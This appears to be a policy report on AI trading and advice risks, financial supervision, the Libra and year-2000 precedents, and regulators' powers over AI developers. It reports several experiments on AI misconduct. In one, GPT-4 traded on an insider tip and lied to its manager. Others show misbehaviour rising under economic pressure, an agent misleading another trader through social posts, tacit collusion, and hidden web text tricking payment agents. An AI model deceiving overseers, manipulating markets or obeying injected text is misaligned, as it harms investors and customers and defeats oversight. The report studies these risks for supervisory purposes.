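| Decision | Human professionals | AI, original instructions | AI, guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Follows one signal, does not trade on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Makes the same trade whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
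| Does not trade whatever the signal | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

With the original instructions, the models avoided herding because they overlooked useful information in the earlier trades. In one round, the earlier traders had mostly bought and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal's accuracy, and valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Taking the earlier trades into account gives 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was right in either case. The guided models did take earlier trades into account. They herded in 47% of decisions, and each time this was the choice with the highest expected profit. A firm that uses AI to trade would presumably give it similar guidance, so the last column may be the better predictor of what firms will do.

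The models were also less rational than the 97.4% suggests. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When they swapped the colours, the models followed the signals only 50.8% of the time and traded in the wrong direction in a quarter of decisions. All the models tested were at least a year old at the time of the presentation.

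Even traders who never herd can move together. Two copies of a model that ignore the crowd will still make the same trade if they interpret the same news in the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that the gap between the asset's price and its true value could explain, and checked how similar the remainders were. For N traders whose remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

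variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because independent mistakes cancel out, but the second stays the same and sets a floor on the variance. In the experiment, one model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so a market with any number of these traders would average out mistakes only about as well as two independent traders.

More capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. Requiring banks to use different AI companies might therefore achieve less than it seems to. The link with capability is tentative because seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them.

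Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones, so acting alike helped when the shared information was correct. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

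The false comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market with a realistic order book and gave models roles such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker. The models followed their instructions even when this lost money. Thousands of customers who copy the same popular trading prompt could therefore sell at the same time, even if they use different models.

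Mixing models does not reliably calm a market either. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, recreated a laboratory market in which six traders forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset is worth 60, but the price depends on the forecasts:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so optimistic forecasts nearly come true. Human traders formed bubbles in five of six markets. Fifteen language models were each tested in markets where every trader was the same model. Five formed bubbles, three priced the asset at or very near 60, and seven did neither. Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. About half of these runs produced a bubble, although only two of the six models had formed bubbles in single-model markets.

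The mixed markets were unstable partly because good models adapted to the other traders. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 when it traded with copies of itself. When it traded with five bubble-forming traders, it began to predict their forecasts, earned more than they did, and made the price swings worse. Testing it only with copies of itself would have suggested that it was a perfectly stabilising trader.

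Other experiments give conflicting results on whether AI traders behave like people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models mostly kept prices near the true value and differed from one another less than humans do. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that models showed familiar human biases, such as expecting recent price trends to continue. The models and set-ups differ, so both results may be right.

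### Collusion without an agreement

Traders who know something valuable have a reason to hold back. Each purchase pushes the price up and gives away part of the secret. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth £12 more than its price, and every lot they buy raises the price by £1. (The figures are invented.)

| Lots bought | Rise in price | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4, competing | £8 | £16 and £16 |
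| 3 and 3, colluding | £6 | £18 and £18 |
| 4.5 and 3, one cheating | £7.50 | £20.25 and £13.50 |

Collusion pays 12.5% more than competition here, but cheating on a colluding partner pays even more. Human cartels usually discourage cheating by communicating and threatening cheats. Collusion also makes the price less accurate, since it reflects only £6 of the £12, compared with £8 under competition.

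Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether programs could reach the colluding outcome without communicating. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of scores for every action in every situation and updates them according to the profits it makes. Two such programs traded against random traders, ordinary investors and a market maker. Each program knew only the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations and measured the result on a scale:

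collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In markets with little random trading, profits were about 10% above the competitive level, and the collusion index averaged about 0.75, where 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

The programs had learned to punish cheating. They did not react when the researchers disturbed the price slightly, but after larger disturbances both programs traded aggressively for about two periods, which cut everyone's profits, and then resumed their restrained trading. The threat of this punishment makes cheating unattractive. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

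In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs also made extra profits, but for a different reason. When a bold strategy does badly by chance, the program gives it a very low score and then avoids it, so the score is never corrected. Both programs end up trading cautiously, which raises profits for both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". An investigator looking for punishments in such a market would find none, although other investors would still be losing money.

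How much this collusion matters in practice depends on how quickly programs can learn. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted one second, the fastest case would take more than three years of ordinary American trading hours. At one millisecond per period, the fastest would take less than a trading day, but the slowest would take more than eight years. Firms can train programs in simulations before using them, but a program trained against copies of itself may not collude with a rival's program. All the traders in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier, although Dou and colleagues say collusion does not strictly require this.

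Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the trading programs made no agreement. This is a fair point about language, and probably about the law, but investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whether the programs agreed to hold back or learned to.

### Breaking rules to reach a target

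Dou's programs broke no rule they had been given, but GPT-4 did in a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers made GPT-4 a stock trader at an invented company, told it that management disapproved of insider trading, and gave it an insider's tip about a lucrative trade. The model traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to do either.

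That experiment showed that such behaviour was possible in one model, which is now very old. *MemeEconomy* (2026) examined a related question in ten newer models by comparing agents' behaviour in normal conditions and in economic desperation. Misaligned behaviour increased in all ten models, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. If desperation made no difference, all ten would move in the same direction by chance in only about one in 500 experiments.

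The increase was 26.3 points for Qwen3-235B and 21.7 for GPT-5.1, but 6.9 for Mistral Small and 8.0 for Qwen3-8B. *MemeEconomy* concludes that the response to pressure does not depend on a model's size. Small and large models did respond in the same direction, but the two small ones reacted much less. The experiment tested economic pressure in general, not insider trading, so it cannot show how often a current model would trade on a tip. But it gives firms a reason to be careful with instructions such as "recover today's losses by the close".

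An agent can also manipulate a market by manipulating other agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes a trading program that controlled a language model posting on a simulated social network. The program learned to mislead another trader that traded on public mood, and increased its own profit by about 50%. This seems the easiest of the three dangers to imagine outside the laboratory, because real traders already read social media and anyone can post there.

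### Why intent and agreement are hard to prove

Much of the law on market misconduct depends on what people meant to do. US commodities law, for example, defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is filled. Legitimate trading programs also cancel orders constantly, so when investigators suspect a person of spoofing, they look for a message that reveals the plan. But if a learning program placed the orders, the trader may have asked only for profit, the engineer may have written only a general method, and neither may have known what the program would do.

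Collusion is similarly hard to prove, because competition law generally requires an agreement or some other form of coordination between firms, and similar behaviour alone is usually not enough. Two firms could use Dou's programs without their staff ever having spoken. Dou and colleagues point to one possible link, a shared supplier that sells the same trading system to competitors. Investigators might then find evidence in the supplier's contracts or sales material, such as a claim that its customers would avoid undercutting one another.

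Language models produce text that investigators can read, whereas a Q-learning program leaves only a table of numbers. Lopez-Lira's traders, for example, had to give a reason for every order. But a written explanation can be false, as GPT-4's report to its manager was in the 2023 experiment.

EU and UK market-abuse rules cover trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, so a civil case can rest largely on a trade's effects, although criminal cases generally still require proof of intent. Both the EU and the UK also require firms to test their trading algorithms and keep effective controls over them, so a supervisor can penalise a firm for failing to control its program without proving that anybody planned the harm.

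Dou's experiment also suggests a test for investigators, who could retrain a suspect program without access to past prices and see whether its unusual profits disappear. This would show how the program kept prices uncompetitive, though it could not prove an agreement. Investigators would need the firm's code and training data, and the test would miss programs that merely trade cautiously.

### How far simulated markets predict real ones

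Simulated markets can show that something is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it will happen. When Hansen and Lee added guidance to the models' instructions, the share of decisions in which the models herded rose from zero to 47%. No supervisor knows which instructions firms will use, so neither percentage can be used to predict how often models will herd in real markets.

Even the size of an effect within a simulation can be hard to reproduce. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) tried to rebuild an earlier simulated market from its published description. The new version mostly showed the same relationships between the variables, but its numbers did not match the original's in any setting where information arrived with a delay. That model used simple programmed traders. Language models add another difficulty because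 developers update and withdraw them. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) ran simulations of a year of trading and found that the models' changes of trading style only partly matched theories of investor behavior.

Real markets have safeguards that could weaken these effects. Firms limit how much a trader can lose, exchanges halt trading after sharp falls, and managers can switch a program off. In Saxena's market, a price could reach many times the asset's value without anyone running out of money. Few firms have given their AI agents broad autonomy so far, which also limits the immediate danger.

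Lopez-Lira used trading rounds because language models were too slow to handle orders in real time. Shared mistakes by language models are therefore more likely to build up over hours or days, through investment decisions and advice, than to cause a crash within seconds. The kind of collusion Dou studied is more plausible in very fast trading, where simple programs get millions of chances to learn.

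In a November 2025 speech, a Federal Reserve official said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability. The experiments support this view. The shared-mistake result from Ross and colleagues is probably the most useful to supervisors because it identifies a condition they can watch for: many AI traders relying on the same misleading information.

Supervisors could check real trading data for signs that AI agents trade alike. Researchers already measure how often investors crowd into the same side of a trade and how closely their holdings move together. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, none of the studies it reviewed had applied such measures to live trading by AI agents. A supervisor would also need to know which orders came from AI, and ideally from which model.

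### How conduct supervisors examine AI in use

The FCA has gone beyond simulations with AI Live Testing, a scheme for firms ready to use AI with real customers. Advai, a London company that specialises in checking AI systems, provides technical help. The FCA says the scheme covers how firms evaluate their AI, including governance, risk management and monitoring. It also helps the regulator learn how AI could change UK markets. Firms at an earlier stage can experiment in the FCA's separate Supercharged Sandbox.

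The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, which worked on retail services such as financial advice and help with debt. The second group began testing in April 2026. Retail Banker International lists the members of the second group as Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome. Their projects include support for investment decisions, explanations of credit scores, anti-money-laundering checks, and payments made by AI agents. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* says testing will finish by the end of 2026 and an evaluation will follow in the first quarter of 2027.

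These trials are more informative than laboratory tests because real customers phrase questions badly, change their minds and misunderstand answers. But trials can miss rare errors. If an agent makes a harmful payment once in every 10,000 transactions, a trial of 1,000 transactions has only about a 10% chance of including one, and it would take about 30,000 to raise the chance to 95%. A large bank could process that many soon after the trial ends and the agent launches. The firms also volunteered, so they are probably more careful than average.

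Separate trials cannot show whether the firms' systems would all make the same mistake. The FCA could find out cheaply by giving every system the same set of invented customers or market events and comparing the answers, much as Ross and colleagues did with their 64 scenarios. If five investment tools all told worried customers to sell the same fund, the FCA would see a pattern that no firm could have found alone.

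Securities regulators elsewhere have mostly worked on guidance. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), their global body, published a supervisory toolkit for AI in capital markets on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes it as a set of non-binding tools that cover an AI system's whole life cycle and apply to older machine learning as well as AI agents. IOSCO next planned to review firms' practices in governance, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). Recordkeeping may be the most valuable of these subjects, because a supervisor cannot reconstruct why an agent made a trade without a record of the model version, the instructions, the data and the orders.

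### Bad advice and unauthorised payments

An AI adviser can give bad investment advice even when it assesses the risks well. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports an experiment in which researchers gave models an investment choice along with irrelevant cues. The cues changed the models' recommendations, but the models' probability estimates stayed close to correct. A supervisor who tested such an adviser by asking factual questions about risk would get good answers and could wrongly conclude that its recommendations were sound.

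A better test would present the same customer several times and change only details that should not matter, such as a name or a remark about the weather. If the recommendation changes, the AI adviser is flawed, however it explains its advice. A human adviser's biases usually affect only that person's clients, but a model used by several banks could push millions of customers towards the same unsuitable product.

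When an AI agent makes a payment, it can be unclear what the customer authorised. Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a train ticket for less than £80, and it buys a non-refundable one for £95. In the UK and the EU, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. Here the customer authorised the agent to buy a ticket, but not at that price, and the bank may have seen only a valid instruction from an approved app. The case is harder if hidden text on a website tricks the agent into paying somebody else.

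Some of the harm from AI agents that make payments is easy to prevent. If the bank's own system enforces an £80 limit, a £95 payment fails even if the agent misunderstands or somebody tricks it. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is much weaker. The FCA's second group of trials includes agentic payments, so its evaluation may offer some of the first supervisory evidence on which controls work with real customers.

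The FCA tests what a firm has built on top of a model, not the model itself. No conduct supervisor is publicly known to test general-purpose models before their developers release them. AISI examines some models before release, but its published tests that financial supervisors use mainly cover hacking and do not show how a model would behave as a trader or adviser.

A conduct test before release would be feasible. Hansen and Lee point out that experiments with AI are far cheaper than those with people, so a supervisor with early access could run a standard set of herding, insider-trading and advice scenarios on each new model. Before hundreds of firms build products on the model, the supervisor could learn, for example, that it is twice as likely as the last one to trade on an insider's tip. The results would not show whether a particular bank's product is safe, because the bank's instructions,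 data and payment limits could change the model's behaviour completely.

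## Two earlier reviews of new technology: Libra and the year 2000 problem

Financial supervisors have at least twice acted on a new technology risk before it could do damage. From 2019 they reviewed Libra, a digital currency that Facebook proposed but that never launched. In the late 1990s they spent more than three years pressing banks to fix the year 2000 problem, a software fault that would take effect on a known date, and the date passed with little disruption. Both efforts relied on conditions that mostly do not hold for frontier AI.

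### Facebook's plan for a global currency

In June 2019, Facebook announced plans for Libra, a stablecoin, which is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its value steady by linking it to other assets. An association of companies based in Geneva would run it, and its backers committed $10 million each, according to Banking Dive. Libra's value would follow a basket of currencies, so it could still change against any one of them. If the basket were half dollars and half euros, for example, and the euro fell 10% against the dollar, an American's coins would lose 5% of their dollar value.

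Earlier digital currencies such as Bitcoin had mostly attracted speculators. Facebook could offer Libra to its more than two billion users, so the currency could have become important before regulators had time to learn from a small version.

The G7 group of large economies set up a working group, which reported that October. *Investigating the impact of global stablecoins* (G7 Working Group on Stablecoins, 2019) describes some risks that apply to a stablecoin of any size, such as money laundering, cyber attacks and unclear legal rights. Holders who are unsure whether they can get their money back may lose confidence in the coin. Other risks arise only at global scale. For instance, if people in a country with a weak currency moved their savings into Libra, their central bank would lose some of its influence over the economy.

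The G7 said that no global stablecoin should start operating until its designers had adequately addressed these risks, and that approval might depend on further conditions even then. Facebook and its partners therefore had to show that Libra was safe before anyone could use it. Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe had left the project by the time the report came out, according to Finextra's *Global stablecoins pose monetary sovereignty risk*.

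### The licence application and the sale

In April 2020 the Libra Association, based in Geneva, applied to FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, for a licence as a payment system. FINMA's *Libra Association* (2020) describes a design that differed considerably from the original, with coins tied to single currencies as well as the coin tied to a basket of currencies. FINMA said it would impose extra requirements for any services with bank-like risks. It had also been in close contact with the Swiss National Bank and more than 20 other authorities, so foreign regulators could influence the review even though they had no power over the association.

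The FSB published ten non-binding recommendations for global stablecoins that October. The first was that authorities should have and use the necessary powers, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Final Recommendations on Global Stablecoins* (2020). The FSB also expected a coin's operators to address risks to financial stability before starting. The BIS's *Recommendations for the Regulation Supervision and Oversight of Global Stablecoins* (2024) records that the FSB published a revised version in July 2023. The project had ended about 18 months earlier.

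The association changed its name to Diem in December 2020 and later gave up the basket for a coin linked only to the dollar. In May 2021 it withdrew its Swiss application, which was at an advanced stage, because it now planned to launch from the United States (FINMA's *Diem withdraws licence application in Switzerland* (2021)). An American bank, Silvergate, was to issue the coin and manage the reserves behind it. The Federal Reserve had concerns about this plan, and five Democratic senators called on Facebook to shut the project down. On 31 January 2022 Diem announced that it was selling its assets to Silvergate for $182 million.

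Levey (2022), in *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey on the Sale of the Diem Group's Assets*, wrote that a senior regulator had called Diem the best-designed stablecoin project the US government had seen. He added that talks with federal regulators had nevertheless made it clear that the project "could not move ahead". Levey had an interest in praising the design, but if his account is right, American officials stopped a project whose design they liked. He mentions no formal refusal, so outsiders cannot judge whether the officials' reasons were good.

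The regulators' main power was their control over access to the financial system. Diem needed a licence to run payments and a bank to issue its coin, and the bank had to satisfy its own supervisors. Facebook could not have launched without permission, because a coin is of little use if people cannot exchange it for ordinary money. The review kept Libra out of use for 31 months and led to a simpler design, but nobody can know how dangerous the coin would have been, because it was never used. The G7 group had also recognised possible benefits, including cheaper payments for some of the 1.7 billion people without adequate access to financial services.

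### The date fault and the bank examinations

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory, so 2000 would look the same as 1900. A program calculating the length of a bank loan made in 1998 and due in 2001 would subtract 98 from 01 and get minus 97 years instead of three. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Brock, 1998), testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, warned of wrong interest calculations, cash machines that refused transactions, and failures in vaults and alarms.

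The five federal regulators of banks, savings institutions and credit unions first wrote to chief executives about the year 2000 problem in June 1996. In a second letter, in May 1997, they set out five phases of work: raising awareness, assessing systems, repairing them, testing the repairs and putting the repaired systems into use. Examiners finished a first round of assessments that December. Three of the five regulators together found more than 5,000 institutions that were not adequately dealing with the problem, most of them credit unions.

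Brock thought the regulators had started late, since this first round should have ended by the summer. He also criticised their terms as vague. They told banks to be "well into" their assessment by a certain date, and the standard questions did not establish which phases a bank had completed. In 1998 the regulators responded to the criticism with more detailed guidance for examiners. The ECB's 2026 letter on AI-enabled attacks has a weakness similar to that of the earlier instructions, because it lets each bank set its own tolerances.

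A second round focused on banks' test results and ended in March 1999. *Status of Year 2000 Progress in the Banking and Financial Services Sector* (Tanoue, 1999) reported that 96.8% of the 10,379 insured banks and savings institutions had a "Satisfactory" rating and 24 had the lowest rating. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which Tanoue chaired, had by then completed 552 corrective actions, ranging from resolutions by a bank's board to ten formal orders. Of the institutions concerned, 488 had since reached a satisfactory rating. Some would have caught up anyway as the deadline approached, but their improvement is still better evidence than a high overall pass rate that supervision changed behaviour.

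The regulators also examined 256 companies that supplied banks with software or data processing, and gave the results to the banks that used those companies. A small bank could therefore learn whether its supplier was ready even if it lacked the expertise to check.

By the end of June 1999, 99% of federally insured institutions had the top rating for year 2000 readiness, according to *Regulators Report That 99% of All Federally Insured Financial Institutions are Prepared* (1999), a release from the FFIEC, the regulators' joint council. "We're not just taking their word for it," said John Hawke, the Comptroller of the Currency. His agency, the OCC (1999), reported that examiners had visited every institution at least twice.

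### Coordination and tests between institutions

A bank with perfect software could still suffer if a foreign payment system failed. In April 1998 the international committees for banking, payments, insurance and securities supervision therefore created the Joint Year 2000 Council. The council shared guidance and planned a web page for every country, listing the people responsible for preparations. Its chairman, Patrikis (1998), told Congress that it was not meant to be a global regulator and had no sweeping powers, but he expected a blank page to put pressure on a country because investors would notice it. He admitted that there was far too little comparable information to say how ready the world was.

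Firms also tested their systems together by setting the clocks forward. In 1999 almost 400 American brokers, funds and other firms simulated trading for the last days of December and the first business day of January. The SEC, the US securities regulator, reported that the tests produced more than 97% of almost 260,000 expected results, and that the date fault caused only four errors. In June the New York Clearing House organised a cross-border payments test with banks from countries including Japan, Germany and Australia (IT World Canada's *Banks emerge unscathed from Y2K test*).

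These tests could find faults that no bank would discover alone, such as a mismatch in date formats between two systems that each worked on their own. They were also unusually realistic, because a computer with its clock set to 3 January 2000 runs under almost the same conditions as it would on that date.

### The Federal Reserve's emergency lending

Fear of the fault could cause trouble even if the computers worked. Early in 1999 many firms said they would trade and lend less around the start of 2000, which could have left healthy banks short of cash. The Federal Reserve (1999) responded in July by announcing a special lending programme, open from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000.

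Financially sound banks could borrow against collateral at 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target interest rate, without showing that they had first tried to borrow elsewhere. A bank that needed $100 million for ten days would have paid a little over $41,000 extra, which was affordable in an emergency but enough to make it look for a cheaper lender. Most commenters on the rate wanted a smaller premium.

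Borrowing peaked at only $1.2 billion, on 30 December. *United States*, the Yale Program on Financial Stability's case study of the programme, cites sources at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who explain that the programme calmed markets mainly through its announcement. Firms had less reason to hoard cash once they knew they could borrow it. The lending programme would be the easiest part of the preparations to reuse after an AI-enabled attack, since a bank waiting for a delayed payment needs cash whatever caused the delay. It would help much less if the attack had cut the bank off from the central bank or corrupted the records of its collateral.

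### Success or exaggeration

In March 2000 the Federal Reserve governor Edward Kelley called the date change a "non-event" (Kelley (2000), in *Learning from Experience*). Some systems did fail. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists double billing by credit card companies and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange, but no serious disruption. The committee thought some faults would never become known, because companies had no incentive to report them. It judged that the estimated $100 billion the United States had spent was justified, though one of the committee's own goals had been to raise awareness of the problem.

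The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) makes the main case against this view in *The Y2K scare*, arguing that most of the money was wasted. Italy's coordinating body first met in February 1999, yet Italy had no more trouble than countries that had spent heavily. Many small businesses also did little and were fine. Quiggin adds that the evidence was available in advance. Consultants had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000, but no critical system failures were reported in 1999. He would have left most systems alone and repaired those that broke.

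Quiggin also explains why so few people in large organisations argued for doing less. Anyone who did would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame for a failure, while those who recommended a full repair could say afterwards that it had worked. The same incentives apply to a supervisor deciding how strongly to warn about an AI model.

Defenders of the programme reply that those who had not prepared benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software makers distributed patches worldwide. The Senate committee suggested that countries had also made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, or had set their computers' clocks back to gain time. Quiggin answers that if shared patches were enough, Australia could have waited for them too.

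Quiggin is persuasive about total spending but less so about banks. He accepts that a few critical systems needed to work continuously, and large payment systems surely belong in that group. A shop can correct a wrong invoice a week later, but a bank that sends thousands of wrong payments may not get the money back. Regulators could have settled part of the argument by keeping unrepaired copies of a few banking systems and setting the copies' clocks to January 2000.

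### Comparison with frontier AI

| Question | Libra | Year 2000 fault | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission? | The issuer needed a licence and a willing bank | Nobody, but regulators could order banks to make repairs | Developers need none from financial supervisors |
| Is the date known? | Regulators could delay the launch | Yes, exactly | Developers set release dates; attackers choose when to attack |
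| Is the flaw known? | Regulators could study the published design | The type was known, but not every place it occurred | Many software flaws are unknown until somebody finds them |
| Can release be reversed? | The coin never reached the public | Nobody could stop the date, though some set clocks back | A developer can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight one |

Libra is a poor guide to how much influence financial supervisors have over AI developers. A criminal can use a model to attack a bank without the criminal, the developer or the model needing access to the payment system. Delaying a model also prevents banks from using it to find flaws in their own systems, whereas keeping Libra off the market did not make any bank less secure. The US export order of June 2026 showed that a government can stop a release, but the Commerce Department issued that order, not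 a financial supervisor.

The year 2000 programme was closer to what supervisors are doing in 2026, because both mainly involve making banks repair old software. The fixed date made that work much easier to organise, because examiners could count back from it to set deadlines and no bank could argue that the danger might never come. Supervisors can also set deadlines for AI-related repairs, as the ECB did when it required plans by October, but there is no date after which a bank that meets them can relax.

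The date fault also stayed the same while people repaired it. Programmers knew what to look for, each correct repair permanently reduced the number of faults left, and they could test for the fault almost completely by setting a clock forward. But attackers who use AI can look for any kind of weakness, change their methods when a bank blocks one, and try again with a better model. A bank that withstands today's best model therefore learns little about whether it could withstand next year's.

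A developer can only partly reverse a release, even of a closed model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it stopped new use, but any exploit a user had already written with them would still have worked on an unpatched computer. With an open-weight model, supervisors would have to raise objections before release. Libra's regulators had that opportunity because Facebook published its plan and then needed their approval. The developer of an open-weight model can publish it without telling any financial supervisor beforehand.

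## Legal powers over AI developers and proposals for review before release

No financial supervisor in the UK, the EU or the United States can stop a developer from releasing an AI model. They have some legal power over technology companies, mainly those that sell services to banks. Much of the risk falls outside this power, because criminals can attack a bank with a model that no bank has bought.

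The table compares the four most relevant laws. Three cover suppliers to financial firms, and the fourth, the EU AI Act, covers AI models.

| Law | Who decides what it covers | What authorities can require | AI developers covered | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties regime | The UK Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice | Information, reviews and resilience tests | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as cloud suppliers | None |
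| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The three European Supervisory Authorities | Information, investigations and inspections | The same three, as technology suppliers | None |
| US Bank Service Company Act | Nobody; it applies when a bank outsources certain work | Examination of that work | Depends on what the bank buys | None |
| EU AI Act | A computing threshold, or the European Commission | Model evaluations, safeguards and incident reports | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | No approval stage, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

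### The UK regime for critical third parties

In 2023 Parliament gave the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA powers over critical third parties, but the regulators could not use these powers until the Treasury designated some companies. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the first four companies are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight began on 13 July 2026.

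The four companies must follow six fundamental rules. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* likens these to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms. The regulators can demand information, order an expert review and require tests of how a supplier would cope with severe disruption. Their strongest sanction is to bar a supplier from serving financial firms.

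These powers cover only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to UK financial firms. If a bank keeps its records on Google's cloud, the regulators can ask Google how it would restore them after an attack, but they cannot use these powers to find out whether Google's latest AI model could carry out the attack. Barring the supplier would not help either, because banks would lose a model they might use for defence while everyone else kept it.

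In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers under the regime by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to this. The July list included the cloud companies but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Both could still be added, because the programme of designations is a rolling one, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

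Designating Anthropic would let regulators make the company plan for a sudden loss of its models, like the one in June, and tell the banks that rely on those models what to expect. To assess a new model's hacking ability, regulators would still depend on AISI and on what Anthropic chose to tell them.

The regulators may also lack the right expertise. At a hearing on 14 July, the MP Bobby Dean asked whether the Bank had the staff and knowledge to hold technology companies to account. Nathanaël Benjamin, a Bank executive director, replied that the Prudential Regulation Authority has entire divisions of specialists in operational resilience (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Those specialists are well suited to examining a data centre's recovery plans, but testing an AI model's capabilities requires different skills.

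### Supplier laws in the EU and the United States

DORA works in much the same way but covers more companies. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that the three European Supervisory Authorities jointly choose the critical providers and supervise them directly. The 19 they chose include Bloomberg, IBM and the telecoms company Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among them. The EU total was still 19 when the UK made its first designations in July 2026, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

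The authorities start from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, so a company can qualify only if financial firms depend on it. An AI developer with a single bank as a customer would not qualify, however dangerous its model was.

Each designated supplier has a lead authority, which can request documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service, but they cannot make the supplier withdraw it from other customers.

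The American law, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, is older and does not require a list of companies. It lets federal banking agencies examine certain outsourced work, such as bookkeeping, cheque processing and statement preparation, as if the bank were doing it itself. An AI service that prepares customers' statements would probably be covered. The position is less clear for a model that a bank's programmers use to look for software flaws. A model that only attackers use falls outside the act because it is not a service to a bank.

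No banking agency is publicly known to have used the act to examine a frontier AI model. An agency that did so could assess how well the model performed the bank's work but could not delay the model's release.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act addresses the danger more directly because it lets an authority intervene based on what a model can do. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term that has a broader meaning in the Act than in finance. In the Act, the term includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so a model can pose systemic risk without threatening any bank.

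The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

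The ESRB points out that the Act also applies to developers based outside the EU, once their model is on the EU market or people in the EU use its output. The ESRB thinks the way the Act is interpreted and enforced could address some of its concerns about hacking.

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. If the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can test the model itself, ask for safeguards and, if necessary, have the developer restrict or withdraw it. These powers are much stronger than those in the supplier laws, but if a developer withdraws a closed model from the EU, a criminal elsewhere can still use it to attack a European bank.

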